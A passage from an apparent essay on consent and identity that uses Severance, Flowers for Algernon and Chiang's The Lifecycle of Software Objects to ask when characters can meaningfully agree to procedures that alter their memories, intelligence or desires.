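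In the television series *Severance*, created by Dan Erickson and first shown in 2022, a company called Lumon puts a chip in its employees' brains that divides their memories. They can't remember their outside lives while at work, or their work while outside. The show calls the self at work the "innie" and the self outside the "outie". An innie steps into the lift at the end of the day and, as far as she can tell, steps straight out of it the next morning, so she never experiences an evening or a weekend.

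In the television series *Severance*, Helly wakes on a conference table knowing almost nothing about herself. She has had a procedure that separates her memories of work from those of the rest of her life. Her new colleagues play her a recording in which her "outie", the self who lives outside work, declares that she is having the procedure of her own free will. Helly tries to resign, and the outie refuses every request. When Helly threatens to cut off her own fingers, the outie tells her in a video, "I am a person. You are not. I make the decisions. You do not."

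Like Maria's copy, Helly is entitled to object whether or not she and her outie are the same person. The outie can justify keeping her there only by claiming to be the same person when she signs and a different one when Helly objects. At the end of the first series, we learn that the outie is Helena Eagan, whose family runs Lumon, and that she had the procedure to make the procedure look respectable. This gave her a reason to ignore her innie's suffering, a conflict of interest that most guardians would have to declare.

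Other people use severance to avoid pain. Mark takes the job so that for eight hours a day he won't grieve for his wife. A politician's wife has the procedure so that someone else will go through labour for her. Both are easy to sympathise with. A patient under general anaesthetic also avoids experiencing an operation, but nobody is awake to feel it. With severance, someone is still awake and suffers without remembering any reason to.

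The second series (2025) contains a case that belongs with Dougherty's impostors. Helena goes to work pretending to be Helly, and Mark's innie, who loves Helly, sleeps with her. He recognises the body but mistakes Helena for Helly. Anyone who thinks that innies and outies are separate people should say that he did not consent. Helly has a complaint as well, since Helena used her name and the body they share. At the end of the series, Mark's outie asks his innie to help rescue his wife, who turns out to be alive, and offers to merge their memories in return. Unusually for an innie, he hears the proposal, argues with it and has the power to refuse. He suspects that a merged Mark would be mostly the outie, who has lived decades longer. He gets the wife out but doesn't follow her.

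### Agreeing before being able to understand

The innies understand their situation quickly once someone explains it. Charlie Gordon, in Daniel Keyes's *Flowers for Algernon* (a 1959 short story and a 1966 novel), agrees to an operation without yet being able to imagine its most important effect. He works in a bakery and, like Leo, has an intellectual disability. Two researchers, Strauss and Nemur, want to raise his intelligence with brain surgery that has worked on a mouse called Algernon.

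Keyes tells the story through reports that Charlie writes himself, so readers can see what he has understood. The researchers warn him that they have tried the procedure only on animals. He writes that he doesn't care if it hurts, because he is strong and will work hard. He seems to think of the operation as a kind of exam. He wants to be clever so that people will like him and he can talk with his friends at the bakery. He can repeat the warning without being able to weigh it. In the novel the researchers also get permission from his sister Norma, whom he hasn't seen for years. The hospital accepts her permission, but she no longer knows him well enough to judge what would suit him.

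At first the operation succeeds. Charlie overtakes his teachers and then the researchers, and comes to realise that his friends at the bakery had been laughing at him. They become frightened of him, and he loses his job. The treatment has given him the intelligence he asked for but defeated his reason for wanting it. Someone deciding in his best interests could have foreseen part of this by asking him why he wanted to be clever.

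Charlie also discovers that Nemur has not read a critical article about his theory, because it appeared in an Indian journal and had not been translated. Charlie then finds the flaw himself when he works out that the gain in intelligence will disappear, and that a larger gain will disappear faster. The researchers had not hidden this from him, since nobody knew it. If they ought to have known more before they operated, Dougherty would count their ignorance against the consent, but Bromwich and Millum would not.

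When Charlie has lost nearly everything he gained, he writes that he is glad he had the chance to be clever and to see so much of the world, even for a short time. This is unusual evidence because the treatment has worn off, so it can no longer be shaping his standards, and he is again roughly the man who agreed to it. But he can no longer remember or understand much of what happened to him, including most of his reasons for anger. At the height of his intelligence, he was furious with Nemur for talking as though he had made a person out of nothing.

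Many readers take the book as a protest against treating people with disabilities as less than human, a protest Charlie himself makes to Nemur. Brent Walter Cline (2012), in *Disability Studies Quarterly*, argues that Keyes's changes between the short story and the novel turn pity for the disabled Charlie into horror of him. If Cline is right, the book encourages readers to see Charlie's original condition as a fate to escape at almost any risk, and so to excuse the researchers too easily. The plot also partly settles how readers judge Charlie's consent, because the treatment's effect had to fade for the tragedy to work. If it had lasted, Charlie would have been a contented genius, and it would have been harder to judge what he had permitted before the treatment.

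Ted Chiang's novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010) doesn't show readers the thoughts of the character who agrees. A company creates "digients", software creatures that learn like young children, and sells them as pets. When the company closes, a few owners keep raising theirs for years. Ana, who used to train zoo animals, looks after Jax. Derek, who designed the digients' bodies, looks after Marco and Polo. As other users move to newer virtual worlds, the digients become isolated, and their owners can't afford to adapt them to the platform everyone else now uses.

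A firm called Binary Desire offers to pay for the right to copy the digients and sell the copies as sexual partners. It would alter what the copies find rewarding so that they would become attached to their customers and enjoy the work. The firm is open about this, and argues that nobody chooses the source of their own desires. Marco says he is willing.

Derek has to decide whether to treat this as Marco's decision. Marco has some education, can argue his case and wants people to take him seriously. Derek has already promised to make him a corporation one day, which would let him sign contracts as a legal person. But Marco has never had a romantic relationship and knows very little about what people do to each other in them. Ana thinks Marco and Jax are not ready. Humans also make their first decisions about sex without experience, though they usually make them one at a time and can stop.

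Ana's own plans make it harder for her to dismiss Marco's consent. She is prepared to take a job with another company, which requires its trainers to wear a drug patch that makes them bond with the digients in their care. Derek is horrified. She would be letting an employer alter whom she loves, much as Binary Desire would alter Marco's copies. The best reason to treat the two cases differently is that Ana has loved people before, so she knows what she would be tampering with, and she could take the patch off.

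Derek accepts Binary Desire's offer for Marco. Marco himself will stay with Derek and move to the new platform, but the company will change what his copies want, and they will remember having agreed. Derek believes that he is respecting Marco's wishes, but he is also in love with Ana and wants to save her from the patch. A guardian with that motive should probably not be the one who decides that his ward is mature enough to consent. Chiang doesn't show what Marco thinks when he is alone or what happens to the copies, so readers have to judge the agreement by what Derek knew when he made it.
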